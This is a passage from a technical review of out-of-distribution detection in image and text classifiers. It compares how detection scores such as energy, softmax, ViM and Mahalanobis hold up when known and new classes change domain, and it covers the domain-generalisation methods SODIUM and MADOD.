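GradNorm measures how much the network's weights would have to change to make its output uniform. ASH-S sets the smaller features to zero and enlarges the others before computing the energy. Guglielmo and Masana's RAS keeps only the order of the features. It replaces the largest feature with the average largest value in the training data, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on, then computes the energy.

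Every score in this selection loses between 8 and 17 points of AUROC on the full-spectrum test, and energy loses the most. Energy beats softmax by 2.5 points on the standard test but trails it by one point on the full-spectrum test, as in the digit experiment. GradNorm scores below energy on the standard test but 8.5 points above it on the full-spectrum test. The standard ranking is therefore a poor guide when the known classes are expected to change style.

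These losses are smaller than those on digits, but the weighted average again understates the loss on csID images. If half of the known-class images were csID, the AUROC on the csID images alone would be 49% for energy, 54% for softmax and 63% for ASH-S. Energy would then be no better than chance at telling a known class in a new style from a new class.

The drop is steeper for classifiers trained on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where energy falls from 87.5% to 59.0%, softmax from 87.4% to 61.4%, and ASH-S from 90.5% to 67.2%.

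ASH-S has the best average on both training sets, but that average depends heavily on the easier new classes. With the full ImageNet, ASH-S reaches about 89% on iNaturalist and on textures. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, it reaches only 54.7%, below the softmax baseline's 56.7%, and GradNorm does best with 61.3%. On the 200-class subset, energy and nearest-neighbour distance fall below 50% on SSB-hard, to 47.6% and 44.1%.

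How well ASH-S works also depends on the type of network. It multiplies the features by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. In a ResNet-50, no feature at this layer is negative, so $r$ is always at least 1. Many newer networks have negative features, which can make $r$ small or negative. On the standard test, the AUROC of ASH-S then falls to 22.7% on a vision transformer and 26.9% on ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network. RAS reaches 81.5% and 84.9% on the same networks, but on the full-spectrum ImageNet test it improves on plain energy by only 3.6 points.

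## When combining the two shifts makes detection harder

Published results on inputs with both shifts seem to contradict each other. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) found that a new class was usually easiest to detect when it also came from a new domain. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a new domain lowered the AUROC of several well-known scores to far below 50%.

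Hsu and colleagues compared sketches of new objects with photographs of known ones, while Lee and colleagues corrupted the images of known and new classes in the same way. AUROC measures how well a detector separates known-class inputs from new-class inputs, so the result depends on which inputs have changed domain.

### Three cases in a simple model

Suppose again that scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that known classes in the source domain have a mean score of 2. A new class lowers the score by 2, and a new domain lowers it by 1. The AUROC then depends only on the gap $\Delta$ between the mean scores of the known-class and the new-class inputs:

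$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two independent scores has variance 2.

| Inputs that change domain | Mean, known classes | Mean, new classes | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.92 |
| New-class inputs only | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.98 |
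| Known-class inputs only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.92 |

If the new domain lowers scores by 3 instead of 1, the AUROC rises above 0.99 when only new-class inputs change domain and falls to 0.24 when only known-class inputs do. When both change, it stays at 0.92. The same sensitivity to domain can therefore make a detector look excellent or worse than chance, depending on which inputs change domain. Full-spectrum tests resemble the case where only known-class inputs change, and several scores fell below 50% AUROC in those tests.

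The last row assumes that the new domain affects both groups equally. More generally, let it lower known-class scores by $b_K$ and new-class scores by $b_N$, let $a$ be the effect of a new class apart from this, and let $s_K$ and $s_N$ be the standard deviations of the two groups in the new domain. If both groups have changed domain,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a + b_N - b_K}{\sqrt{s_K^2+s_N^2}}\right)$$

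A fall in the AUROC then has two possible causes:

- Unequal effects. If the new domain lowers known-class scores by 2 and new-class scores by 1, the AUROC is 0.76.
- Damaged features. Blur or noise may remove the details that distinguish known from new classes. If this halves $a$ from 2 to 1, the AUROC is again 0.76. It is also 0.76 if $a$ stays at 2 but both standard deviations double.

We can't tell which of these happened from the AUROC alone, unless it falls below 50%. Damaged features can shrink the gap between known-class and new-class scores to zero, but they do not reverse it. The gap reverses only if known-class scores fall further than new-class scores.

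Detection is harder still when only some of the inputs in a stream have changed domain. If half of each group changes, the AUROC is the average of the four rows in the table, which is 0.90 for a domain effect of 1 and 0.77 for an effect of 3. Detection gets worse here even though the new domain affects both groups equally and leaves the features intact.

### When only the new classes change domain

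Hsu and colleagues used DomainNet, where each image has a label for its object and its domain. They split the 345 objects in half and trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of the first half. In every test, the familiar images were other photographs of these objects, and the unfamiliar images had a new object, a new domain or both. Hsu and colleagues count all three kinds as out-of-distribution, so a sketch of a known object should get a low score here.

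They compared four detectors, none of which used unfamiliar images for tuning. Two were maximum softmax probability and a Mahalanobis distance summed over several layers of the network. The third was ODIN, an earlier method that divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax. ODIN also alters each image slightly to raise its score, and the increase tends to be larger for familiar images.

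The fourth was their own method, DeConf-C. It builds on the fact that a classifier's probabilities are conditional on the image being familiar. The probability of "dog", for example, is the probability that the image is familiar *and* shows a dog, divided by the probability that it is familiar. For a strange image these might be 0.09 and 0.10, and the classifier would output "dog" with a probability of 90%. DeConf computes each logit as a quotient too, which encourages the numerator and denominator to learn these two roles but doesn't guarantee it. The largest numerator is the score. In DeConf-C, each numerator is the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the weights of a class.

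The table gives the AUROC in percent against photographs of known objects.

| Test images | What is new | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new objects | Class | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| Sketches, known objects | Domain | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches, new objects | Both | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| Infographics, known objects | Domain | 79.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
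| Infographics, new objects | Both | 82.1 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 90.9 |
| Doodles, known objects | Domain | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
| Doodles, new objects | Both | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Uniform noise | Both | 54.7 | 75.6 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Gaussian noise | Both | 71.3 | 95.5 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

For softmax, ODIN and DeConf-C, new objects in photographs are always harder to detect than new objects in any of the other three domains. The model predicts this when only the new-class inputs change domain. There are exceptions elsewhere in the table. With the Mahalanobis score, new objects are slightly harder to detect than known ones among infographics and doodles. Softmax does worse on both kinds of random noise than on new objects in photographs, although noise differs from the training images in every respect.

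The table does not show that DeConf-C can recognise a new object in a doodle. Hsu and colleagues also report results with the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar photographs, and the next table gives the share of images that DeConf-C then rejects.

| Domain | Known objects rejected | New objects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 5% | 14.0% |
| Sketches | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Infographics | 45.4% | 49.6% |
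| Doodles | 83.1% | 86.6% |

DeConf-C rejects 86.6% of the doodles of new objects, but also 83.1% of the doodles of known ones. Its AUROC of 97.4% mostly reflects how well it separates doodles from photographs.

The model also allows a rough estimate of how well the scores separate known from new objects within a domain. If known-object sketches have an AUROC of $A_1$ against the familiar photographs and new-object sketches have one of $A_2$, the AUROC between the two groups of sketches is

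$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(A_2) - \Phi^{-1}(A_1)\big)$$

For both softmax and DeConf-C, this comes to about 59% for sketches, 54% for infographics and 52% to 53% for doodles. For photographs, the measured values are 75% and 70%, respectively. The estimates assume normal scores with equal spread, and Hsu and colleagues do not report this comparison, but the rejection rates support the same conclusion. So the experiment in which the combined shift looked easiest also suggests that detection would get much worse if the known objects changed domain too.

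If the effects of a new class and a new domain added up, the AUROC on sketches of new objects would be about 94% for DeConf-C and 91% for softmax. The measured values are 89.1% and 81.8%, so the additive model overestimates AUROC here. A new object lowers the score less in a sketch than in a photograph, perhaps because the network recognises less in sketches to begin with.

### When both groups change domain

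Lee and colleagues argue that known and new classes usually change domain together. A change in weather, for example, affects both familiar cars and unfamiliar vehicles. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) also gives a driving example, in which a system trained to recognise cars by day might meet bicycles, a new class, or have to work at night, a new domain. Neither paper tests its detectors on driving scenes. The closest substitute is the artificial snow and fog that Lee and colleagues add to ordinary photographs.

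Lee and colleagues' main experiment uses a RegNetY-16GF, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The new classes come from five other datasets: ImageNet-O, Places, SUN, iNaturalist and Textures. They applied 15 types of corruption to all the test images, known and new, at the highest of five severity levels. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects and JPEG compression. They repeated the experiment with a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100. The table shows the average AUROC in percent.

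| Score | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.9 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 61.6 |
| Energy | 85.5 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 64.3 |
| ODIN | 81.9 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 64.5 |
| GradNorm | 57.3 | 77.4 | 43.6 | 50.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.9 | 37.8 | 81.2 | 65.4 |
| ViM | 87.6 | 30.3 | 75.6 | 62.9 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 80.6 | 26.3 | 70.0 | 59.2 |
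| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length 1 | 90.5 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 63.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.0 | 50.7 | 82.5 | 64.7 |

Relative Mahalanobis subtracts a second distance, measured from the training set as a whole, from the distance to the closest class.

In the model, softmax's drop on ImageNet corresponds to the gap shrinking from 1.6 standard deviations to 0.9. Damaged features could explain this, since a heavily blurred photo of a dog contains less evidence that it shows a dog. But corruption may also have lowered known-class scores more than new-class scores. Checking this would require the mean scores for known and new classes on both clean and corrupted images.

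ViM, nearest neighbour and the last-layer Mahalanobis score have AUROCs below 50% on ImageNet, so corruption must have affected their scores for known-class and new-class images unequally. ViM's AUROC is lowest, at 18.9%, when the new classes come from iNaturalist. At the threshold that accepts 95% of corrupted known-class images, ViM also accepts 99.4% of corrupted iNaturalist images.

GradNorm is the only score in the table that improves under corruption, from 57.3% to 77.4% on ImageNet. This is weak evidence that corruption can help, because GradNorm did so poorly on the clean images. Guglielmo and Masana measured 83.3% for it on clean images, with a different network and partly different test sets. Researchers also disagree about the direction of the score. Lee and colleagues describe the gradient as larger for unfamiliar inputs, while Wang and colleagues describe it as larger for familiar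 ones. On CIFAR-100, GradNorm stays close to chance even after it improves.

CLIP's broader training does not prevent the losses. Lee and colleagues also tested MCM, a detector for CLIP that compares an image with the names of the known classes. On corrupted images, its AUROC fell from 96.4% to 81.4%, and the share of new-class images it accepted at the usual threshold rose from 14.4% to 63.1%. MCM still outperforms softmax on the ImageNet network when images are corrupted, but if we convert AUROC with the formula above, both lose about half of the gap between known and new classes.

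Real streams may mix several conditions. Lee and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on mixed streams. With clean and noisy images combined, softmax reached 67.4% and energy 76.8%. With all 15 corruptions in one stream, these scores fell to 62.7% and 63.0%. The model predicts some loss from mixing alone, but it doesn't explain why ODIN reached 92.2% on that same stream.

### Why stored training statistics can reverse the ranking

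The scores that fell below 50% all compare an image with a stored description of the training images. Lee and colleagues suggest that these descriptions no longer match the test data after corruption. This mismatch does not fully explain a reversed ranking, because new-class images should look unfamiliar too. Something else must make corrupted *known* classes look less familiar than corrupted new ones.

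One possible explanation is geometric. Suppose a single feature separates the classes, with known-class images at 0 and new-class images at 4. A score based on distance from 0 separates them perfectly. Now suppose corruption lowers the feature by 3 in every image, moving known-class images to −3 and new-class images to 1. The groups are still 4 apart, but the known classes are now at a distance of 3 from the stored centre and the new ones at a distance of 1. The ranking reverses because both groups moved while the centre stayed at 0.

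With many features, let $x$ be the position of a new-class image relative to the centre of the known classes, and let corruption move every image by the same vector $v$. The squared distance of the new-class image then exceeds that of a known-class image at the centre by

$$\lVert x+v\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + 2\,x^{\top}v$$

This is negative if $v$ moves images in the direction opposite to $x$ by more than half the length of $x$. A displacement at right angles to $x$, however large, leaves the difference unchanged. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random displacement would be almost at right angles to $x$. So this explanation requires corruption to push images systematically away from the new classes.

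The displacements could also differ between the groups. Corruption might move a picture of a dog a long way by removing the features typical of dogs, while a picture of a new class has fewer such features to lose. Lee and colleagues tested neither explanation, but some of their results help to narrow down the causes:

- The line between the average features of corrupted known-class and corrupted new-class images still separates the two groups well. Finding this line requires the true labels of the test images, so it isn't a usable detector, but it shows that the features keep much of the information that the distance scores fail to use.
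- Energy alone reaches 76.2% on the same corrupted images, so ViM's penalty for the residual must cause its reversal.
- Scaling the features to length 1 raises the Mahalanobis score from 26.3% to 62.0%. Changes in the length of the feature vector therefore seem to cause much of its reversal. They can't be the only cause in general, since nearest-neighbour distance also uses scaled features and falls to 37.8%.

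None of these scores falls below 50% in the CIFAR-100 columns of the table. The CIFAR-100 network was trained on mixtures of distorted images, a technique called AugMix, which may have made its features less sensitive to corruption. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differ in image size, network and new classes. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin transformer on CIFAR-100, however, ViM fell from 66.3% to 45.8%. The reversal evidently depends on the network, and storing training statistics doesn't always cause it.

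### Shifts of different strength

The experiments so far compare a shift with no shift. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) varies the strength of both shifts in images of new classes, while leaving the ImageNet photographs of known classes unchanged. The same researchers also did the work on the semantic difference space.

To measure the shifts, they split CLIP's feature vectors into two halves, one for content and one for appearance. They learned the split from text alone, because captions are easy to edit. Given the captions "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a house", for example, training aims to place the first two close together in the content half, and the first and third close together in the appearance half. The split also works, though not perfectly, for images, which CLIP represents in the same space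 as text. With the content half alone, CLIP still classifies 67.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 70.1% for the full vector. With the appearance half alone, it classifies 7.3% correctly, which is low but well above the 0.1% expected by chance.

A test image's distance from similar ImageNet-1K images, measured separately in each half, gives its degree of semantic and covariate shift. Long and colleagues sorted 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of each shift. They also generated a second test set with an image model, using 51 styles from "iPhone photographic" to "papercut collage". The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each one-level increase in shift. All detectors used a ResNet-50.

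| Score | ImageNet-21K: semantic | ImageNet-21K: covariate | Generated: semantic | Generated: covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

A larger semantic shift makes detection easier in every row, as expected, but a larger covariate shift makes it harder on ImageNet-21K. Under the additive model, a larger covariate shift should make detection easier, because only the new-class images change. The effect of 2 points per level adds up to 14 points from the lowest level to the highest.

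Long and colleagues explain this by the limited range of styles in ImageNet-21K. A mild change of style makes the content harder for the network to recognize, but isn't striking enough to look unfamiliar. Papercuts and other extreme styles are so unusual that the detector reacts to the style directly. In the model, a mild shift might reduce the class effect from 2 to 1.5 and add a domain effect of 0.2, which lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89. An extreme shift might halve the class effect but add a domain effect of 3, which raises the AUROC above 0.99.

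In ImageNet-21K the two shifts tend to occur together, so Long and colleagues had to leave out combinations with too few images. Many of the rarest combinations pair unusual appearance with familiar content, which should make detection difficult. Omitting them would make detection at high covariate levels look easier than it is, so the omission cannot explain the decline. In the other test set, all the new-class images are generated and the known-class images are real, so a detector may respond to traces of the image generator at every level.

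Wang and colleagues measured the two shifts on separate datasets, comparing ordinary ImageNet photographs with corrupted images (ImageNet-C), known classes in other styles (ImageNet-R), and new classes at two levels of difficulty. Maximum logit had an AUROC of 67.9% for corrupted images, 86.7% for other styles, 80.3% for the easier new classes, and 75.1% for the harder ones. A change of domain can therefore be easier or harder to detect than a new class, so the order that Hsu and colleagues found on DomainNet does not hold for every kind of domain shift.

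These separate results can also predict what happens when only the known classes change domain. The formula for comparing two shifted groups gives an AUROC of about 40% for ImageNet-R against the easy new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured 40.4% for maximum logit when they compared ImageNet-R with ImageNet-OOD. Their new classes and networks were different, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the simple model is adequate for rough predictions of this kind. For corrupted images, the formula predicts an AUROC of 65%.

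### Medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical tasks:

- MIDOG: recognising dividing cells in microscope images of tumours. The changed-domain images come from other scanners. The near-OOD images show other types of tumour, some of them from dogs, and most also come from a different scanner or laboratory.
- PhaKIR: recognising instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. The changed-domain images contain smoke, and the near-OOD images show other instruments, partly in other operations.
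- OASIS-3: telling Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in brain scans. The changed-domain images come from another scanner or a different type of MRI scan. The near-OOD images show strokes or brain tumours, or come from CT.

In every comparison, the familiar images are unshifted. Gutbrod and colleagues treat a change of scanner as a shift to detect, arguing that medical training data are often too limited for a classifier to handle it. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

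| Score | MIDOG: scanner | MIDOG: near-OOD | PhaKIR: smoke | PhaKIR: near-OOD | OASIS-3: scan type or scanner | OASIS-3: near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.4 | 55.9 | 32.0 | 50.2 | 37.0 | 53.5 |
| Energy | 54.5 | 56.9 | 32.0 | 40.2 | 33.9 | 49.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.0 | 61.6 | 34.1 | 55.4 | 98.8 | 97.7 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 58.6 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 76.5 | 96.3 | 96.2 |
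| ViM | 59.7 | 62.7 | 72.4 | 81.1 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 99.2 | 91.8 | 65.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The multi-layer Mahalanobis score has by far the best near-OOD results, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that these results may be misleading. The score almost perfectly separates a group of MIDOG images that differ from the training images in species, tumour type, scanner and laboratory. It does much worse on a group where only the tumour type differs. The researchers conclude that the score relies heavily on the change of domain, which is most visible in the early layers that respond to edges and colours. The score also had an advantage because it used examples of unfamiliar images to set each layer's weight.

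Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between layers in a network trained on four classes of CIFAR-10. The other six classes produced almost the same activations as the known ones in the early layers and differed only in the later layers. House numbers from SVHN produced very different activations in the early layers but more similar ones in the later layers. A detector that includes early layers therefore has an advantage if only the images it should reject come from a new domain. In a hospital with a new scanner, it would also reject images from ordinary patients. In MIDOG, the multi-layer score detects a change of scanner better (99.2%) than new tumour types (91.8%).

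Some of the benchmark's near-OOD cases don't belong to a new class under the classifier's labels. A dividing cell in a different tumour is still a dividing cell, and a CT scan of a patient with Alzheimer's disease still has the label "Alzheimer's". Gutbrod and colleagues deliberately included such cases when they expected the classifier to be unreliable on them, so their results don't cleanly separate the effects of class and domain.

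The surgical videos show that a new domain can also make images look more familiar to the classifier. One of the near-OOD sets, EndoSeg18, shows robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs. Both the instruments and the setting are new, while the images to be accepted still come from the training domain, so the additive model predicts easy detection. Yet the scores based on probabilities or logits had an average AUROC of only 33.7%. When the classifier labelled an image "grasper", its average probability for that label was 79% on training-domain images and 94% on EndoSeg18 images. The features of the EndoSeg18 images lie close to those of graspers, and Gutbrod and colleagues suspect that the classifier tends to give this label to any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class.

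Smoke had a similar effect, with an AUROC of 32% for softmax and energy. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that smoke often leaves the instrument visible, so the network may hardly respond to it. That would explain an AUROC near 50% but not one well below it. Surgeons produce smoke when they use heat to seal tissue, so the smoky images may contain a larger share of instruments that the classifier recognises easily.

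### Text

The same two shifts affect text classifiers. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on the label, and background features $\phi_b$, which don't. In a film review, the words that express approval are semantic and the word "film" is background. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), a study of language models, uses the same division.

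If the two kinds of feature are independent, the background cancels out of the ideal classifier's probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y) \;\propto\; p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

A change of domain should therefore not affect a softmax score, while a score based on the probability of the whole text, $p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$, should change with either shift. Arora and colleagues tested this with two language models of similar size. They trained RoBERTa as a classifier and scored texts by its maximum softmax probability. They trained GPT-2 to predict the next word and scored texts by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the words on average. The table shows some of their results as AUROC in percent.

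| Training data | Test data | What is new | Softmax | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | Class | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| Wikipedia, 4 categories | Wikipedia, 10 other categories | Class | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Domain | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Domain | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from other genres (MNLI) | Domain | 75.6 | 96.7 |
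| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs from another source (RTE) | Domain | 76.5 | 68.0 |

Softmax was better at detecting new classes in both comparisons, and perplexity was better at detecting a new domain in 11 of 12, with the exception in the last row. Softmax detected new domains to some extent, but it was close to chance where the classifier still worked well. For example, the classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on business reviews than on film reviews, and softmax detected the business reviews with an AUROC of 57.5%. Near-chance detection is better here for a user who wants known classes accepted in any domain.

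Arora and colleagues acknowledge that both shifts often occur at once, but they sort each test set by its main shift and don't test combinations. The additive model can illustrate what might happen. Suppose a single system had the class effects of the news data and the domain effects of the move from SST-2 to business reviews. The resulting AUROC, in percent, would be:

| Inputs that change domain | Softmax | Perplexity |
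|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 60 |
| New-class inputs only | 84 | 99 |
| Known-class inputs only | 73 | 2 |
| Both | 79 | 60 |

The numbers combine results from unrelated datasets, so they are not a forecast for any real system, but they show how misleading a benchmark could be if only its new-class texts came from another domain. Perplexity would easily score best on such a benchmark, but it would reject nearly all known-class texts from the new domain before rejecting any new-class text from the old one.

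The difference between the two scores may also shrink as classifiers grow. With a larger version of RoBERTa, softmax became much better at distinguishing film reviews from business reviews, while its detection of new topics hardly changed. Arora and colleagues suspect that the larger model also learns some background features.

Perplexity has its own weakness because language models assign repetitive text a very high probability. In one test set, the phrase "and true is true" appears five times at the end of a sentence. Any reader would notice this change of background, but the AUROC of perplexity was only 19.6%. As with the robotic instruments, the unusual inputs scored as more familiar than the ordinary ones.

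## Training a detector for a domain it has not seen

A developer may expect a detector to meet a new domain but have no images from it. Labelled data from several other domains can still help. In PACS, a model can learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons of dogs which properties of a dog stay the same across styles, and those properties might also hold in sketches. Researchers call this approach domain generalisation, and most of their work concerns classification accuracy. Detecting new classes is harder because the training data contain neither the new domain nor the new classes.

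### The invariance premise

The approach rests on the premise that some features $h(X)$ have the same distribution within each known class in every domain, including domains that nobody has seen yet. With $P_e$ for the distribution in domain $e$:

$$P_e(h(X) \mid Y=y) = P_{e'}(h(X) \mid Y=y) \quad \text{for every known class } y \text{ and all domains } e, e'$$

This is the same-domain assumption applied to features instead of images. If it holds, the same guarantees again apply to a detector that uses only these features.

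A network that gives every image the same features satisfies the equation because it is perfectly invariant, but it can't detect anything. Training it to classify as well forces it to separate known classes, such as dogs and elephants, but neither invariance nor classification forces it to separate dogs from a new class, such as houses. A method therefore needs something more to detect new classes.

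### How SODIUM works

SODIUM, the method that Wang and colleagues built on this premise, has six steps:

1. Train an image-translation network on the source domains. One encoder turns an image $x$ into a content vector $s = E_s(x)$, another turns it into a variation vector $v = E_v(x)$, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the image from the two.
2. Re-render each training image. Keep its content, replace its variation with random numbers $v'$ from a standard normal distribution, and decode the result: $x' = D(s, v')$. A photographed dog should come out as the same dog in an invented style.
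3. Penalise the classifier if the features of the two versions differ. The penalty $R_{\text{inv}}$ is the average of $\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert$.
4. Make artificial new-class images. Take two training images with different labels, mix their content vectors into $\hat s = \lambda_1 s_1 + \lambda_2 s_2$ with random weights, and decode $\hat s$ with a random variation to get an image $\hat x$. Discard the mixture if $\hat s$ is too probable under a Gaussian fitted to the content vectors of any known class, since it may just be another dog.
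5. Push the energy scores of known and artificial images apart, using the penalty $R_{\text{new}}$ below.
6. Train the classifier on the sum of the ordinary classification loss, $\beta_1 R_{\text{inv}}$ and $\beta_2 R_{\text{new}}$. Each weight $\beta$ grows while its penalty exceeds a set tolerance and shrinks when the penalty is below it.

With $S$ for the energy score, the penalty in step 5 is

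$$R_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max(0,\, a - S(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[\max(0,\, S(\hat x) - b)^2\big], \qquad a > b$$

Suppose $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 8. A real dog that scores 12 adds nothing, a real dog that scores 9 adds 1, and an artificial image that scores 11 adds 9.

The finished classifier works with any post-hoc detector and needs no adaptation to the test domain.

### Three experiments

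Wang and colleagues tested SODIUM on three datasets. PACS has seven classes in four styles, and VLCS combines four photograph collections that share five classes. ColoredMNIST consists of coloured digits labelled either "0 to 4" or "5 to 9", with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Its three domains differ in the correlation between colour and label, which is +90%, +80% and −90%.

Each test excluded one domain and one class from training. All test images came from the excluded domain, and they included both the known classes and the excluded class. The researchers repeated the test with different classes excluded until they had covered at least 40% of the classes, and they ran each choice twice.

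They compared SODIUM with four other ways of training:

- ordinary training on all source domains pooled
- IRM, which looks for features on which the same final layer is optimal in every domain
- Mixup, which blends training images
- MBDG, which re-renders images as SODIUM does but compares the class probabilities of the two versions instead of their features

They attached four detectors to each classifier: maximum softmax probability, energy, a one-class support vector machine, and DDU, which scores an image by the density of its features under one Gaussian per class. The table shows ordinary training, the alternative with the best single detector on each dataset, and SODIUM. All figures are percentages.

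| Dataset | Training | AUROC, mean of four detectors | AUROC, best detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Ordinary | 50.8 | 52.2 | 34.7 |
| ColoredMNIST | MBDG | 58.9 | 62.9 | 52.9 |
| ColoredMNIST | SODIUM | 77.8 | 81.8 | 70.9 |
| PACS | Ordinary | 65.8 | 80.1 | 84.5 |
| PACS | IRM | 66.5 | 81.1 | 84.0 |
| PACS | SODIUM | 79.3 | 87.9 | 85.9 |
| VLCS | Ordinary | 58.8 | 72.0 | 80.3 |
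| VLCS | IRM | 58.5 | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| VLCS | SODIUM | 75.5 | 80.1 | 78.3 |

The paper emphasises the mean over detectors, where SODIUM leads the best alternative by 12 to 13 points on PACS and VLCS. But this mean includes detectors that hardly work on the other classifiers. The one-class support vector machine, for example, reaches only 35.5% on VLCS after ordinary training. A developer would use the best detector, which reduces the lead to 6.8 points on PACS and 7.6 on VLCS. The size of the VLCS lead is uncertain because SODIUM and IRM both have standard errors of about 6.5 points there.

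On VLCS, SODIUM is also less accurate than ordinary training, by 2 points overall and by 6 points on VOC2007, one of the four collections.

In ColoredMNIST, colour is positively correlated with the label in two domains, and the correlation is reversed in the third. Ordinary training on the first two gave 10.2% accuracy on the third, about what a classifier would get by relying on colour. SODIUM reached 67.1%. A classifier that used only shape could reach about 75%, because some labels are wrong.

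The detection result on ColoredMNIST is harder to interpret because the new class in at least one run was the digit 9. The labelling rule assigns 9s to the existing class "5 to 9", so the digit is more like a new variety of a known class than an unrelated class.

### How much the invariance contributes

Wang and colleagues also trained one version of the classifier with neither penalty and another with only the invariance penalty. The table gives the AUROC in percent for two of the detectors.

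| Penalties | ColoredMNIST, energy | PACS, energy | VLCS, energy | PACS, DDU | VLCS, DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 80.1 | 72.0 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| Invariance only | 67.3 | 80.9 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 60.9 |
| Invariance and energy margin | 81.6 | 87.9 | 78.6 | 85.7 | 80.1 |

On photographs and artwork, the invariance penalty alone raised the AUROC of the energy score by less than one point. Nearly all the improvement came after adding the artificial new classes and the energy margin. The penalty helped DDU much more on PACS, which makes sense because DDU measures the position of the features directly.

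The table has no row for the energy margin alone, so the invariance may still matter when the two are combined. A later method from the same group provides some evidence that it does.

### Real classes in place of mixtures

Mixing a dog and an elephant only recombines content the two animals already have. A house has straight edges, windows and no legs, so it may be very different from any such mixture. A new class such as "horse" is more favourable, since a horse plausibly falls somewhere between the known animals. The published averages combine all choices of new class, so they don't show whether SODIUM works equally well for horses and houses.

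Wang, Zhao and Chen (2024), in *MADOD*, use real images instead. Their method applies meta-learning, which means training on many small tasks so that the result transfers to further tasks. Each task temporarily treats one known class as new:

1. Choose a known class at random, say "giraffe", and set its images aside. Draw small sets of images of the other classes from all source domains.
2. Adapt the final layer to this reduced set of classes, with a penalty for changing the output when an image is re-rendered in a random style.
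3. Update the whole network so that the adapted classifier labels further images of the remaining classes correctly, while giving them higher energy scores than the giraffes.
4. After many such tasks, freeze the features and retrain the final layer on all known classes, including giraffes.

The network therefore trains on differences between real classes in several styles. But the stand-ins still come from the training data, so a dataset of only animals would never provide anything like a house.

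With its best detector, MADOD reached an AUROC of 88.7% on PACS and 79.7% on VLCS, compared with 81.1% and 72.8% for the best of nine other methods. SODIUM was not among the nine, but the MADOD and SODIUM papers report the same detection results for ordinary training and MBDG, which suggests that their tests are comparable. If so, MADOD and SODIUM perform about equally well on PACS and VLCS, but SODIUM does much better on ColoredMNIST, with 81.8% to MADOD's 65.2%.

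A possible reason is that the two methods apply the invariance penalty in different places. MADOD applies it to the classifier's output, as does MBDG, which also scores low on ColoredMNIST (62.9%). SODIUM applies it to the features, and its 2023 paper argues that features carry information about new classes that the output has lost. But MADOD and SODIUM differ in several other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

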